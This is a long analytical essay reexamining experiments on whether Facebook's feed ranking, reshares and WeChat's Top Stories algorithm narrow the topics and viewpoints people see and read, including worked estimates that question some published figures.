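### Whether reshares made feeds more varied

Guess and colleagues did not measure how evenly feeds were spread over topics, but their results give some hints. Political news is a small part of a Facebook feed, and reshares supplied most of it. Halving a small topic's share of a feed makes the feed less varied by the entropy measure, unless the replacement posts are on even rarer topics. Reshares therefore probably widened the range of topics for the average user, though they may have narrowed it for someone whose relatives reshare only politics.

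Without reshares, like-minded sources' share of the feed fell from 53.7% to 51.1% and cross-cutting sources' share fell from 20.7% to 19.7%, while ideologically moderate sources' share rose from 22.6% to 26.2%. About 3% of content had no classification. Reshares thus increased the proportion of the feed from both political sides and reduced the proportion from the middle. The chronological feed had shifted the mix in the same direction as removing reshares did.

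By the rough method above, about 62% of friends' reshares came from like-minded sources and 24% from cross-cutting ones, compared with 51% and 20% of the remaining posts. Reshares were therefore more political in both directions, and in nearly the same proportion. One might have expected them to be the most one-sided part of the feed, because people tend to pass on articles they agree with and to have friends like themselves.

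### Pushing down like-minded sources

Before their experiment, Nyhan and colleagues measured how one-sided feeds were for all American adults who used Facebook at least monthly, about 231 million people. From late June to late September 2020, the median user got 50.4% of their content from like-minded sources and 14.7% from cross-cutting ones. The like-minded share was 55% for political posts and 47% for news.

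| Like-minded share of a user's feed | Percentage of users |
|---|---|
| Over 75% | 20.6% |
| 50% to 75% | 30.6% |
| 25% to 50% | 25.6% |
| Under 25% | 23.1% |

Only about a fifth of the 231 million users had feeds that fit the popular idea of an echo chamber, but that is still nearly 48 million people. Just 32.2% of users got a quarter or more of their content from cross-cutting sources. Among people who opened Facebook every day, 21.1% got over three quarters of their content from like-minded sources, hardly more than among other users.

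The experiment ran over the same three months as the other two, and 23,377 people completed at least one survey after the election. For a random half of participants, Facebook demoted all posts from like-minded sources, political or not. Participants did not know which group they were in. Facebook included non-political posts partly because demoting only politics and news would hardly have changed some people's feeds. The posts that Zaman and colleagues collected suggest another reason. Non-political Pages and groups supplied 30.8% of the political posts, even though only 13.6% of what they published was political, so demoting only political Pages would have missed much of the politics.

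| Source | Posts a day, normal feed | Posts a day, like-minded sources demoted | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like-minded | 143 (53.7%) | 92 (36.2%) | −51 |
| Cross-cutting | 55 (20.7%) | 71 (27.9%) | +16 |
| Neutral | 69 (25.6%) | 92 (35.9%) | +23 |
| Total | 267 | 255 | −12 |

About two fifths of the share that like-minded sources lost went to cross-cutting sources and the rest went to neutral sources, much as the team had expected.

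Demoting like-minded sources also cut uncivil content from 3.15% to 2.81% of what people saw, and content from sources that had repeatedly posted misinformation from 0.76% to 0.55%. Like-minded sources had apparently been supplying a disproportionate share of both.

### Four feeds compared

The three Facebook experiments report the same averages for participants whose feeds stayed normal, so the table below puts their results side by side. The last column measures variety of viewpoint as the Shannon entropy of the three kinds of source, treating them as if they were topics. The maximum is 1.099, for a feed with a third of each. The neutral column is the remainder after the other two, so it includes the few posts without a classification.

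| Feed | Like-minded | Cross-cutting | Neutral and other | Like-minded as a percentage of the two sides | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal ranked feed | 53.7% | 20.7% | 25.6% | 72% | 1.009 |
| Ranked, no reshares | 51.1% | 19.7% | 29.2% | 72% | 1.023 |
| Chronological | 48.1% | 18.7% | 33.2% | 72% | 1.032 |
| Ranked, like-minded sources demoted | 36.2% | 27.9% | 35.9% | 56% | 1.092 |

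Removing reshares and switching off ranking each raised the entropy slightly, entirely because neutral sources gained share. Only the experiment that targeted like-minded sources changed the balance between the two sides.

The entropy figures describe the average feed, which is more mixed than most people's feeds. If half of a group saw only like-minded posts and the other half saw only cross-cutting ones, the average would look perfectly balanced. There is also no obvious reason to treat a third of each kind as ideal.

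### What people did with the posts

In Nyhan and colleagues' experiment, people with altered feeds clicked on and reacted to like-minded posts less in total, by 0.24 standard deviations, and to cross-cutting posts more, by 0.11 standard deviations. But they were more likely to respond to each like-minded post they saw than people with the normal feed were, and less likely to respond to each cross-cutting post.

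An example with invented rates shows how both can happen. Suppose someone with the normal feed responds to 5% of like-minded posts and 3% of cross-cutting ones, which makes about 7.2 and 1.7 responses a day. With the altered feed, the rates become 5.5% and 2.8%, but the person sees 51 fewer like-minded posts and 16 more cross-cutting ones each day. Daily responses therefore fall to about 5.1 for like-minded posts and rise to about 2.0 for cross-cutting ones.

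The measured changes in engagement rates were small. The rate of clicks and reactions changed by +0.04 standard deviations for like-minded posts and −0.06 for cross-cutting posts. The rate of comments and reshares changed by +0.13 for like-minded posts and −0.02 for cross-cutting posts.

Nyhan and colleagues attribute this to people's tendency to seek out congenial content, which a change of algorithm can't fully counteract. But the demotion itself could have produced the pattern. A demoted like-minded post needed a higher predicted chance of a response to be shown, so the ones people saw were probably the most appealing. Cross-cutting posts had less competition, so less appealing ones were shown. Response rates would then shift even if nobody's tastes had changed. Whichever explanation is right, participants responded to more cross-cutting posts in total than people with normal feeds did.

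### Eight measures of attitudes

From surveys of participants before and after the election, Nyhan and colleagues built eight measures, specified in advance, covering affective polarization, ideological extremity, views that line up with one's ideology or party, and beliefs about the election. None changed significantly. Seven estimates were within 0.03 standard deviations of zero. The eighth, on whether people's votes and opinions of the candidates matched their ideology, was 0.056. The researchers also looked for effects within groups, such as conservatives, people with little political knowledge, or people whose feeds had been especially one-sided. None of these 272 comparisons was significant after they corrected for the number of tests.

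The researchers offer several explanations. Political content is a small part of a Facebook feed, and Facebook is a small part of what most people read and watch. It is also hard to change anyone's mind during a presidential election. For ethical reasons, the team only reduced like-minded content, and increasing it might have had a larger effect on polarization. The experiment also could not undo the effects of years of earlier Facebook use, although the results did not differ between long-standing and newer users.

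Averages could still hide an effect on a small group with extreme feeds. The University of Technology Sydney's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026) describes a more recent paper on another experiment from the 2020 election. For three months, Facebook removed posts by sources that had repeatedly spread misinformation from the feeds of half of nearly 16,000 users, and exposure to untrustworthy content fell by about 70%. Nearly 80% of such content went to 23% of users. None of the ten outcomes changed, even among the heaviest consumers, though the estimates for them are less precise.

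These results are about people's attitudes, so they are not evidence against filter bubbles in what people see. About half of the median user's feed came from their own political side.

### Fewer posts from friends

The feeds in these experiments still depended heavily on friends. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found that this had changed by 2025. That year it rejected a claim by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American competition regulator, that Meta held a monopoly over apps for keeping up with friends and family, partly because people now use Facebook and Instagram much as they use TikTok. The FTC's appeal was still pending on 27 August 2026 (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026).

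Americans spent 17% of their Facebook time on friends' content in January 2025, down almost a quarter from two years earlier, when the share must have been about 22%. On Instagram, the share fell by more than a third over the same period, from about 11% to 7%.

According to the court, the main reason is that people post less. Smartphones made it easy to send a photo to a group chat instead of to several hundred acquaintances, and public posting became less normal. Cheap mobile data made video easy to watch anywhere, recommendation algorithms got much better at finding it, and TikTok's success pushed Meta to copy the format. An internal Instagram presentation said ranking was unlikely to have caused the decline, and warned that the app was running out of posts from friends and family to show. This matters for the filter-bubble argument because friends' posts can become scarcer in a feed without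 an algorithm hiding them.

The court also noted that after ten years, a Facebook user's friend list is full of people from college or summer camp whose posts interest the user less. In the 2012 experiment, weak ties like these accounted for most of the sharing that the feed caused. The acquaintances most likely to share something unfamiliar may therefore also be the ones whose posts people are most willing to skip.

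The ruling cites two of Meta's own experiments. In one, Facebook showed some users 20% more content from friends and others 20% less. Time on Facebook hardly changed in either group. The court took this as a sign that users don't want more from their friends, whatever they say in surveys. But the change was small, so an effect on time could be hard to detect. If friends supplied 25% of the feed at the time, their share would have risen only to 30% in one group and fallen only to 20% in the other.

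In the other experiment, Instagram withheld Reels, its short videos from strangers, from a control group. Users with Reels spent almost 50% more time in the app, and a similar test on Facebook had similar results. As the court describes them, both experiments measured how much people used the apps but not how varied the content was. They became public in a case where Meta benefited from showing that people prefer strangers' videos to friends' posts, although the court found them persuasive.

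The decline also limits how far the reshare experiment applies today. The court's figure for friends' part of the Facebook feed is under 15%, while Meta's is 25%. If reshares explain the difference, friends' reshares make up about a tenth of the feed. In 2020, all reshares, including those from Pages and groups, made up more than a quarter. Removing reshares now would probably take away less political news than it did then. Recommended posts from strangers would also compete for the freed space, which in 2020 went mainly to posts from groups. The effect on variety would depend on which posts the algorithm chose, and the two 2020 experiments can't be used to predict that because the feeds they changed contained so little recommended content.

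## WeChat, 2022: what friends' shares and the algorithm each showed

Unlike the Facebook experiments, a two-week experiment in WeChat's Top Stories channel in January 2022 compared friends' shares with an algorithm's own choices. Huang and colleagues measured how often each source showed people articles on topics they had not been reading. Friends' shares did so slightly more often, by about 1.3 articles in every 100. The true difference between the two sources is probably much larger, because most of what the friend groups saw also came from the algorithm.

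### Articles that friends endorse

Top Stories is a feed of articles and videos inside WeChat. WeChat launched it to compete with Jinri Toutiao, a news app that had 239 million monthly users at the end of 2018, according to TechNode (2019). Huang and Schneider (2019) noted in *China Business Corner* that Toutiao's owner, ByteDance, had played down social sharing. WeChat, by contrast, wanted people to read what their friends were reading.

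Friends' articles reach the feed through a "Wow" button, which appears under each title in the channel and at the end of each article. *Understanding WeChat User Preferences and "Wow" Diffusion* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2021) describes a tap on it as both a share and a like. Tapping it puts the article in the Top Stories feeds of the reader's contacts, with the reader's name underneath. Opening an article stays private, so contacts see only what someone is willing to endorse in front of colleagues and relatives. In 2019 WeChat also tested personal pages listing everything a user had endorsed in the past seven days, and critics objected to making people reveal their interests.

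The channel lists friends' articles strictly by time of endorsement, latest first, whereas Facebook's ranking model determines which friends' posts a user is likely to see. Top Stories is a good place for a comparison because no algorithm reorders what friends supply.

### How the algorithm picked its articles

The algorithm selects a small set of candidates from a much larger pool, then sorts them by a relevance score. Huang and colleagues give only this outline for articles, but engineers at Tencent, WeChat's owner, have described the channel's video feed in more detail.

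Recommendation systems work in two steps because an accurate prediction model takes too long to run on millions of items. A simpler process, called matching, first cuts them to a few hundred. *Improving Accuracy and Diversity in Matching of Recommendation with Diversified Preference Network* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes one such process. It starts from the videos a user has watched and fetches the 100 most similar videos for each. It does much the same for the user's favourite tags and publishers, then adds up the scores and passes on the 500 videos with the highest scores. The weight given to a watched video falls by 5% with each step back through the user's history, so a video watched 14 places ago has about half the weight of the latest one.

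Candidates chosen this way tend to stay close to what the user already likes. They can still move away from it, because two videos count as similar if, for example, they share a tag or the same people watch both. In one of the engineers' examples, a video of an Apple event leads through the tags "iPhone" and "fast charge" to a video about new charging technology.

Variety also depends on which matching method the engineers pick. In a test on data from Top Stories, the 500 candidates covered an average of 42 categories with a method modelled on YouTube's and 63 with the engineers' own. WeChat runs dozens of matching methods at once, and the experiment tested whatever combination was then in use for articles.

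Variety also depends on what happens after ranking. According to *Graph Exploration Matters* (Yang and Xia, 2023), the top-ranked items are usually very similar to the user's strongest interests, so the video feed limited how many items with the same category or tag could appear. If the article feed had a similar rule in 2022, the algorithm's articles were more varied than they would have been based on its predictions alone.

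Huang and colleagues acknowledge that excluding contacts' articles from the algorithm's pool may have slightly weakened the algorithm by removing some articles it would have chosen. The effect was probably small, given how many articles remained.

The experiment isolated friends' shares less completely than it isolated the algorithm's choices. More than 90% of a typical participant's contacts were outside the experiment and presumably used the ordinary channel, which mixes both sources, so some of the articles they endorsed must have reached them through the algorithm. Friends' shares were therefore partly a selection from what the algorithm had shown those friends.

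### The three groups

The experiment ran from 14 to 27 January 2022 with 2,141,267 users, whom WeChat randomly assigned to three groups. The last two columns of the table come from Huang and colleagues' regression tables, assuming that each observation is one article appearing on one user's screen.

| Group | Source of articles | Friends' names | Users | Articles seen | Articles per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
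| Algorithm | Algorithm only | None | 713,774 | 32.1 million | 45.0 |
| Friends, names shown | Friends, then algorithm | Visible | 713,761 | 32.8 million | 45.9 |
| Friends, names hidden | Friends, then algorithm | Hidden | 713,732 | 32.6 million | 45.7 |

The algorithm group and the names-hidden group both saw articles without names attached, so comparing them isolates the effect of where the articles came from. The two friend groups received the same kind of articles, so comparing them isolates the effect of seeing who endorsed an article. Comparing the algorithm group with the names-shown group captures both effects together, and is closest to the choice a platform faces.

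Names should make no difference to exposure, because they don't affect which articles WeChat delivers. So if the two friend groups had differed noticeably in what appeared on screen, something would have been wrong with the experiment.

The comparison of sources also reflects how each one orders articles. The algorithm puts its best guesses first, while friends' articles appear by time. Since people see only as far as they scroll, the order affects which articles they see.

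The groups grew as people opened the channel, from about 121,500 users each on the first day to nearly 714,000 on the last, and stayed close in size throughout. Huang and colleagues also compared the groups on 12 characteristics from before the experiment, including age, number of contacts and time spent reading. None of the 36 comparisons was significant at the 5% level, though chance alone would typically produce one or two significant differences. Another 711,813 users received exactly the same feed as the names-shown group, and their clicks, reading time and sharing did not differ significantly from that group's.

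The researchers are not independent of Tencent, which owns WeChat. Leyu Lin works there, and Shan Huang, the lead author, is a consultant to the company who helped build WeChat's system for running experiments, according to HKU Business School's page on Huang. Outsiders can see the data only under a non-disclosure agreement. But the exposure result went against the algorithm, which was WeChat's newer method, so a wish to please the company probably doesn't explain that result.

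### What counted as an unfamiliar topic

Each article has one main tag from WeChat's list of 60, such as education, religion or society. The researchers scored each article for non-redundancy and marginal diversity against the user's past month of reading, which averaged only 12.5 articles. A person who opened 12 articles can have covered at most 12 of the 60 topics, so at least 48 would count as unfamiliar, including some that the person reads about regularly. For example, if one in 20 of the articles someone reads is about science, there is a 54% chance (0.95¹²) that none of their last 12 was, and a new science article would then count as unfamiliar. This affects all three groups alike, so it does not bias the comparison, but a high score is weak evidence that an article was far from someone's usual reading.

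The tags are also imprecise. Yang and Xia say that categories on Top Stories are sometimes inaccurate, and that entropy treats every pair of categories as equally far apart, although fashion is much closer to music than to technology. If the unfamiliar articles that friends shared tended to be on closely related topics and the algorithm's on distant ones, or the reverse, neither measure would show the difference.

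### Friends' shares were slightly less familiar

Both friend groups saw more articles on unfamiliar topics than the algorithm group did, and both gaps were statistically significant.

| Difference from the algorithm group | Friends, names shown | Friends, names hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Articles on unfamiliar topics | +1.26 points (1.14 to 1.39) | +1.31 points (1.19 to 1.44) |
| Marginal diversity per article | +0.0021 (0.0015 to 0.0027) | +0.0016 (0.0009 to 0.0022) |

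The brackets hold 95% confidence intervals. As expected, the two friend groups did not differ significantly from each other on either measure.

Huang and colleagues write the first row as percentages ("1.26% higher"), which could mean either percentage points or a relative increase. Their charts suggest percentage points. Both measures are labelled in per cent, and the 0.0021 difference in entropy falls on an axis marked in tenths of a per cent, so the researchers seem to have multiplied the plain differences by 100. They give no starting level, but if, for example, 40 in every 100 of the algorithm's articles were on unfamiliar topics, the names-shown group would have seen 41.26.

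The gap per person is tiny. The average user in the names-shown group saw about 46 articles in two weeks, and 1.26% of 46 is about 0.6, or roughly one extra article on an unfamiliar topic every three or four weeks.

The entropy result is about the size one would expect, though it looks even smaller. For a reader whose history is 6 sports articles, 4 on finance and 2 on health, an article on a new topic raises entropy by 0.193 and another sports article lowers it by 0.027, a difference of 0.221. If 1.26 in every 100 articles were on a new topic instead of sports, average entropy would rise by 0.0028. If they replaced articles on health, the reader's least common topic, it would rise by 0.0019. The measured differences of 0.0021 and 0.0016 are close to these, which suggests that both measures reflect the same modest shift.

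Including users with no reading history narrows the gap between the groups on both measures, because any article scores 1 for non-redundancy and 0 for marginal diversity for these users, whether it comes from friends' shares or the algorithm.

The 2012 Facebook experiment on hidden links suggested that friends bring people items they would otherwise miss, but it did not examine what the items were about. On WeChat, some of the items friends shared were on topics absent from the person's recent reading. Huang and colleagues attribute this to a person's contacts having mixed interests, while the algorithm tailors its choices to one individual.

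A simpler explanation, which the experiment can't rule out, is that any feed that ignores a person's reading history will probably stray from it more often than one an algorithm builds from that history. Friends don't choose articles based on a particular contact's reading history, and a random draw from WeChat's articles wouldn't depend on it either. To learn whether friends are especially good at supplying variety, the researchers would have needed a fourth kind of feed, such as random or generally popular articles.

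### How much of the friends' feed came from friends

Friends endorse few articles, so WeChat had to fill the gaps in the friend groups' feeds with the algorithm's choices. In Zhang and colleagues' data, users endorsed about 1.2% of the articles they saw, so a person who saw 45 articles in two weeks would endorse about one a month. The data covered only fairly active users, so the average across all users is probably lower.

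Huang and colleagues do not report how much of the feed was backfill, but their regression tables allow an estimate of about 88.5%. For the two friend groups, the regressions on everything people saw have 65,385,359 observations, and those on friends' articles alone have 7,529,256. Friends therefore supplied about 11.5% of the articles, or roughly 5 of the 46 that each person saw.

So the experiment compared a feed that came entirely from the algorithm with one that came mostly from the algorithm. If the backfill was just like the feed of the algorithm group, the whole gap between the groups must come from friends' articles:

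gap per friend's article = gap between groups / share of articles from friends

Dividing by 0.115 gives 1.26 / 0.115 = 11.0 percentage points for the names-shown group and 1.31 / 0.115 = 11.4 for the names-hidden group. A friend's article would then be on an unfamiliar topic about 11 points more often than the algorithm's article it replaced. With the invented starting level of 40 in 100, about 51 in 100 friends' articles would be on unfamiliar topics. The same division gives entropy differences of 0.018 and 0.014 per friend's article.

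This difference is much larger than the published one. If it is right, friends' shares were clearly the more varied source and ran out. But the estimate is very sensitive to the assumption about backfill. There was nearly eight times as much backfill as friends' material, so even a slight difference between the backfill and the algorithm group's feed would change the result a lot. The table uses a gap between groups of 1.285 points, midway between the two results.

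| How often backfill was on unfamiliar topics, compared with the algorithm group's feed | Implied gap per friend's article |
|---|---|
| 1 point less often | 18.9 points |
| 0.5 points less often | 15.0 points |
| Equally often | 11.2 points |
| 0.5 points more often | 7.3 points |
| 1 point more often | 3.5 points |

The backfill may have been slightly more or slightly less familiar than the algorithm group's feed. In the friend groups, friends' articles took the first few places, so users who scrolled equally far saw slightly fewer of the algorithm's lower-ranked choices. If those are the least familiar ones, as the account by Yang and Xia suggests, the backfill was a little more familiar and the true gap is above 11 points. But the algorithm also adjusts to each user in real time. A user who opened a friend's article on gardening may then have received more gardening articles as backfill,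 all on a topic missing from the earlier history. In that case, some of the gap between the groups comes from the backfill, and the true gap per friend's article is smaller. By calling their results lower bounds, the researchers also assume that this second effect was small.

The estimate also depends on how the researchers averaged. They describe their results as averages per article, which suggests that every article counted equally and that 11.5% is the right share to use. If they instead averaged each user's articles first and then averaged over users, people who rarely open the channel would count for more, and these people see a higher proportion of friends' articles because those come first. Suppose one user sees 5 articles, 4 of them from friends, and another sees 95, 7 of them from friends. Friends supply 11% of the 100 articles, but the average of the two users' shares is 44%. With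 a share of 44%, the gap per friend's article would be only about 3 points.

*AI versus Friends in Recommending Online Content* (2023) seems to describe the same experiment, with the same three groups and over 2.1 million users, but its abstract says the friend groups saw "primarily" content recommended by friends. That is hard to reconcile with the 11.5% figure and is another reason for caution. "Primarily" may mean that friends' articles came first, or the regressions on friends' articles may have left some of them out. If friends supplied half of the feed, the gap per friend's article would be about 2.6 points, so friends' shares would still have an advantage, but a modest one.

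Some users received no articles from friends, and Huang and colleagues repeated the comparison without the users likely to be in that position. Nobody in the algorithm group received friends' articles, so the researchers could identify these users only in the friend groups, and dropping them there alone would have made the groups differ. So they trained a model on the friend groups to predict who would receive friends' articles, using each user's age, sex, city, number of contacts and number of friends' articles received in the previous month. The model was right about 82% of the time. They applied it to all three groups and kept only the users it predicted would receive friends' articles.

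Among these users, friends' shares again showed more unfamiliar topics. The chart for this comparison has an axis that runs to 2 points instead of 1.5, so the gap was probably somewhat wider, as one would expect with less backfill. (Fewer users also mean wider confidence intervals, which could explain part of the longer axis.)

The gap between the algorithm and friends' shares was smaller for people with few contacts, which is what backfill would produce, since fewer contacts usually endorse fewer articles. The gap was also smaller for younger users, but backfill can't explain that. By the same kind of estimate as before, friends supplied about 16% of the articles seen by users under 30, compared with 12% for those aged 30 to 59 and 8% for those aged 60 or over. The larger share from friends should have widened the gap for the young, so their friends' articles must have differed less from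 the algorithm's choices, either because young people's friends share more of their interests or because the algorithm explores more for them. The gap seems to have been wider for women than for men, although friends supplied about 11.6% of the articles for both.

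## WeChat, 2022: what users opened, and how far the result reaches

In the WeChat experiment, friends' shares exposed people to slightly more unfamiliar topics than the algorithm did, but people with the algorithm's feed opened more articles on such topics. Huang and colleagues treat this reversal as evidence against filter bubbles. It weakens one version of the idea, but the effect is small and was measured only for topics, in one channel of the app, over two weeks.

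### Fewer new topics on screen, more among the clicks

Huang and colleagues scored the articles people opened in the same way as the articles they saw, by comparing them with what each person had read in the month before. The table uses the friend group with hidden names as the baseline because that group had neither the algorithm-only feed nor visible names.

| Difference from friends, names hidden | Algorithm | Friends, names shown |
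|---|---|---|
| New topics, articles seen | −1.31% | No significant difference |
| New topics, articles opened | +2.82% (2.67 to 2.96) | +0.68% (0.55 to 0.82) |
| Marginal diversity, articles seen | −0.0016 | No significant difference |
| Marginal diversity, articles opened | +0.0051 (0.0046 to 0.0056) | +0.0017 (0.0013 to 0.0022) |

Friends' names raised the novelty of what people opened by a quarter to a third as much as the algorithm did. Because names can't change how people respond to backfill, the researchers compared the two friend groups only on friends' articles. They therefore treat 0.68 as an upper limit on what names could add across the whole feed. Because of the backfill, they also treat 2.82 as a lower limit on what the algorithm could add.

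### How less on screen can become more read

Take two invented feeds of 100 articles each. Feed A has more articles on new topics, but people are less inclined to open them.

| | Feed A | Feed B |
|---|---|---|
| New-topic articles on screen | 40 | 38 |
| Chance of a click on each | 5% | 8% |
| New-topic clicks | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Other articles on screen | 60 | 62 |
| Chance of a click on each | 12% | 12% |
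| Other clicks | 7.2 | 7.4 |
| New topics as a share of all clicks | 22% | 29% |

Someone who studied only the screens would call Feed A more varied, and someone who studied only the clicks would choose Feed B. The two are linked by a simple rule:

new clicks / familiar clicks = (new articles seen / familiar articles seen) × (click rate on new / click rate on familiar)

For Feed A this is 0.667 × 0.417 = 0.28, and for Feed B it is 0.613 × 0.667 = 0.41. Feed A's advantage on screen is about 9%, while Feed B's advantage in relative appeal is 60%. Small differences in how attractive the unfamiliar articles are can easily outweigh small differences in how many appear.

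### Who clicks on what

To see whether something like this happened on WeChat, Huang and colleagues estimated how the chance of a click depended on whether the article's topic was new to the user. They used logistic regression, which works with odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A 15% chance of a click is odds of 15/85, or 0.176. The estimates accounted for the user's sex, age, city and number of contacts, and for the article's popularity and place in the feed.

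People avoided new topics in all three groups. The odds of a click on a new-topic article were 0.518 times the odds for a familiar one, so someone with a 15% chance of opening a familiar article would have about an 8% chance of opening an unfamiliar one. For marginal diversity, the odds ratio was 0.249 per unit of entropy, but one article usually adds far less than a unit. For a reader with 6 sports articles and 4 finance articles, a health article scores 0.261 higher on marginal diversity than another sports article, which lowers the odds of a click by about 30%.

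The algorithm weakened this preference for the familiar, raising the odds ratio for new topics from about 0.50 in the names-hidden group to 0.55 (a multiplier of 1.098). Among friends' articles, showing names raised the ratio from about 0.41 to 0.43 (a multiplier of 1.035). For marginal diversity, the multipliers, which statisticians call interactions, were 1.340 for the algorithm and 1.090 for names.

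The regressions without adjustments for age, position and so on are easier to picture, because they convert directly into ordinary click rates.

| Articles | Click rate, familiar topics | Click rate, new topics | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm group, everything seen | 16.8% | 10.4% | 0.57 |
| Names hidden, everything seen | 15.9% | 9.1% | 0.53 |
| Names shown, everything seen | 15.9% | 9.2% | 0.54 |
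| Names hidden, friends' articles only | 12.0% | 5.2% | 0.40 |
| Names shown, friends' articles only | 12.7% | 5.7% | 0.42 |

The first three rows are close together because the algorithm supplied most of the feed in every group. But people opened a friend's article on a new topic half as often as one from the algorithm (5.2% against 10.4%), even though friends' articles came first in the feed, where people usually click more.

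The likely reason is that the algorithm shows someone an article on an unfamiliar topic only when it predicts that person will be interested. But a friend who taps "Wow" on an article about fishing shares it with every contact, including the many who don't fish.

Huang and colleagues explain the general preference for familiar topics with two older ideas from psychology. People look for material that fits what they already like (selective exposure), and they come to like things because they have seen them before (the mere exposure effect). Neither idea is needed to explain why the algorithm's unfamiliar articles did better than friends' did.

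### The size of the reversal

The click rates don't fit well with the published 2.82%. Suppose that new topics made up half of the articles on the names-hidden group's screens and, reading the percentages as percentage points, 48.7% of those on the algorithm group's. At the click rates in the table, new topics would then make up 36.5% of the articles opened in the names-hidden group and 36.9% in the algorithm group, a gap of 0.4 points. No other starting share makes the gap noticeably bigger.

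One possible explanation is that the published percentages are relative increases, although the paper's charts suggest percentage points. With the same starting share of one half, the exposure gap would then be about 0.65 points instead of 1.31. Given the click rates, new topics would make up 37.5% of articles opened in the algorithm group, compared with 36.5%, a relative increase of 2.8%, almost exactly the published figure. The estimated advantage of friends' articles on screen would also fall from about 11 points to about 6. Alternatively, the researchers may have averaged each person's clicks first and then averaged over people, which would give people who open few articles more weight than the click regressions do.

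The direction of the result is the same under either explanation. With half of the articles on new topics, the average person in the algorithm group opened about 6.1 articles in two weeks, 2.3 of them on new topics, compared with about 5.7 and 2.1 in the names-hidden group. The difference is one extra article on a new topic every nine or ten weeks. The algorithm group also opened about as many extra articles on familiar topics, so much of the gain comes from people reading more overall.

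It is less clear whether the reversal would hold in a feed of only friends' articles. The next table applies the measured click rates to 100 articles from each source. For friends' articles, it uses the click rates measured when friends' names were hidden, and both estimates of how much more often those articles were on new topics.

| Source of 100 articles | On new topics | New-topic clicks | Familiar clicks | New topics as a share of clicks |
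|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | 50 | 5.2 | 8.4 | 38% |
| Friends, 6 points higher | 56 | 2.9 | 5.3 | 35% |
| Friends, 11 points higher | 61 | 3.1 | 4.7 | 40% |

Users open far more unfamiliar articles through the algorithm than through friends' shares. Whether unfamiliar articles also make up a larger share of all the articles they open through the algorithm depends on which estimate is right. So 2.82 is not a safe lower bound for the gap in share, because putting more friends' articles in the feed could shrink the gap or reverse it. The calculation is rough, since friends' articles went mostly to people whose contacts share a lot, who may click differently from everyone else.

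### Men and women, young and old

Huang and colleagues found that, in every group of users they examined, the algorithm raised the novelty of what people opened, and its effect was at least as large as that of names. The algorithm's effect on novelty was largest for men, middle-aged people and people with many contacts. Names made more difference to women, older people and people with few contacts.

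The algorithm increased women's tendency to click on unfamiliar topics more than men's, multiplying the odds ratio for new topics by 1.12 among women and 1.08 among men. Yet it raised the novelty of men's reading more. The researchers attribute this to the algorithm also showing women fewer unfamiliar articles than friends did, which cancelled part of the gain. The difference between the sexes in click tendency is only about twice its standard error, and with so many subgroups, some differences of that size would appear by chance.

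The results by age are similarly awkward. The algorithm's multiplier was 1.09 for people under 30, 1.10 for those between 30 and 59, and 1.06 for the oldest group. The multiplier for names was 1.00 for the youngest group and 1.06 for the oldest. Young users seem to have been indifferent to their contacts' names when deciding whether to try a new topic. The paper's appendix therefore lists them among the people for whom the algorithm most outweighed names, even though the algorithm's own effect was slightly larger for users aged 30 to 59. It also lists people with few contacts, which is harder to explain, because backfill probably made up most of their feed in the friend groups, so the two feeds should have differed less.

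These results are not a good basis for designing a feed for women or for people over 60, because the ranking changes with the measure and most of the gaps are small.

### Clicks for the algorithm, shares for friends

*AI versus Friends in Recommending Online Content*, which seems to cover the same experiment, reports that the algorithm's feed had a higher click rate and longer reading times, while the friends' feed had a higher sharing rate and people were more likely to come back to the platform.

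The choice of articles accounted for most of the algorithm's lead in clicks and reading time, and for most of friends' lead in sharing. The names shown under articles contributed to the higher rate of return. These results make sense if people use different standards to choose what to read and what to endorse. An algorithm trained largely on clicks will find articles that people want to open, while a friend's "Wow" identifies an article that someone was happy to endorse, and others may be too. The size of the differences also varied with how active the user was, how many names appeared under an article and how similar the people connected by the content were.

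This matters for the reversal because Huang and colleagues measured engagement with unfamiliar topics only by clicks, and clicks are one of the things WeChat's algorithm is built to maximise. If people shared articles on unfamiliar topics more often when they came from friends than when the algorithm chose them, a measure based on sharing might favour friends. Huang and colleagues don't report that comparison.

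Platforms can combine sources. After studying a change to recommendations at Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, researchers favoured hybrid systems that weight the different algorithms according to each user's characteristics (McDonough School of Business, 2026).

### What the result does to the filter-bubble claim

Huang and colleagues conclude that their findings challenge the assumption that algorithms inherently reinforce filter bubbles, and that algorithms have a "constructive role" in getting people to read diverse content. The first conclusion is partly right. The algorithm didn't leave people reading fewer unfamiliar things than the alternative did, so it didn't create a filter bubble in that sense. But Pariser's complaint was about what disappears from the screen, and the algorithm did slightly narrow what people were shown.

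The comparison also has no group without an algorithm, since backfill took up most of the friend groups' feeds. The month of reading that defined "familiar" came from ordinary use of WeChat, where the algorithm was already running. If it had narrowed a user's interests before January 2022, that user's reading history would cover few topics, and an article on almost anything else would count as new.

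The researchers' reliance on one month of history is a more serious problem for clicks than for exposure. WeChat's algorithm uses far more past behaviour, as well as what the user is doing at the moment. Someone who reads about astronomy every few months may have no astronomy in the one-month record, while the algorithm may have years of data on that interest. The measure would count an astronomy article as unfamiliar, even though the person is quite likely to click on it. Friends don't have that data, so the measure may show the algorithm broadening people's reading when it has only matched an old interest.

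The algorithm's quick reactions could inflate its score too. Suppose the reader with 6 sports articles and 4 finance articles opens one on gardening, and the algorithm then shows four more, which the reader also opens. Because the study compares every article with the original history, it would score these five the same as five articles on five different new topics. But the reader's entropy would rise from 0.673 to 1.09 with the gardening articles and to 1.62 with the five topics. The published figures don't show which case was more common. Measuring each person's entropy over the whole two weeks, as Holtz and colleagues did at Spotify, would have distinguished the two cases.

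Topic tags also don't record viewpoint, so articles for and against a school reform would both be tagged as education. The study therefore provides no evidence on whether filter bubbles limit the political views people see.

The experiment also leaves out most of the reading that people do on WeChat through friends. *Friend Network as Gatekeeper* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2020) reports that 57% of the articles a WeChat user read came directly from accounts the user subscribed to, and 43% came through friends. Of the articles from friends, 71% came through Moments (a stream of contacts' posts in time order), 18% through group chats and 11% through private chats. Everyone in the experiment could still use these channels, so people in the algorithm group lost friends' articles in Top Stories but could still find plenty of them in Moments. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about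 what would happen to people who had no friends' shares anywhere.

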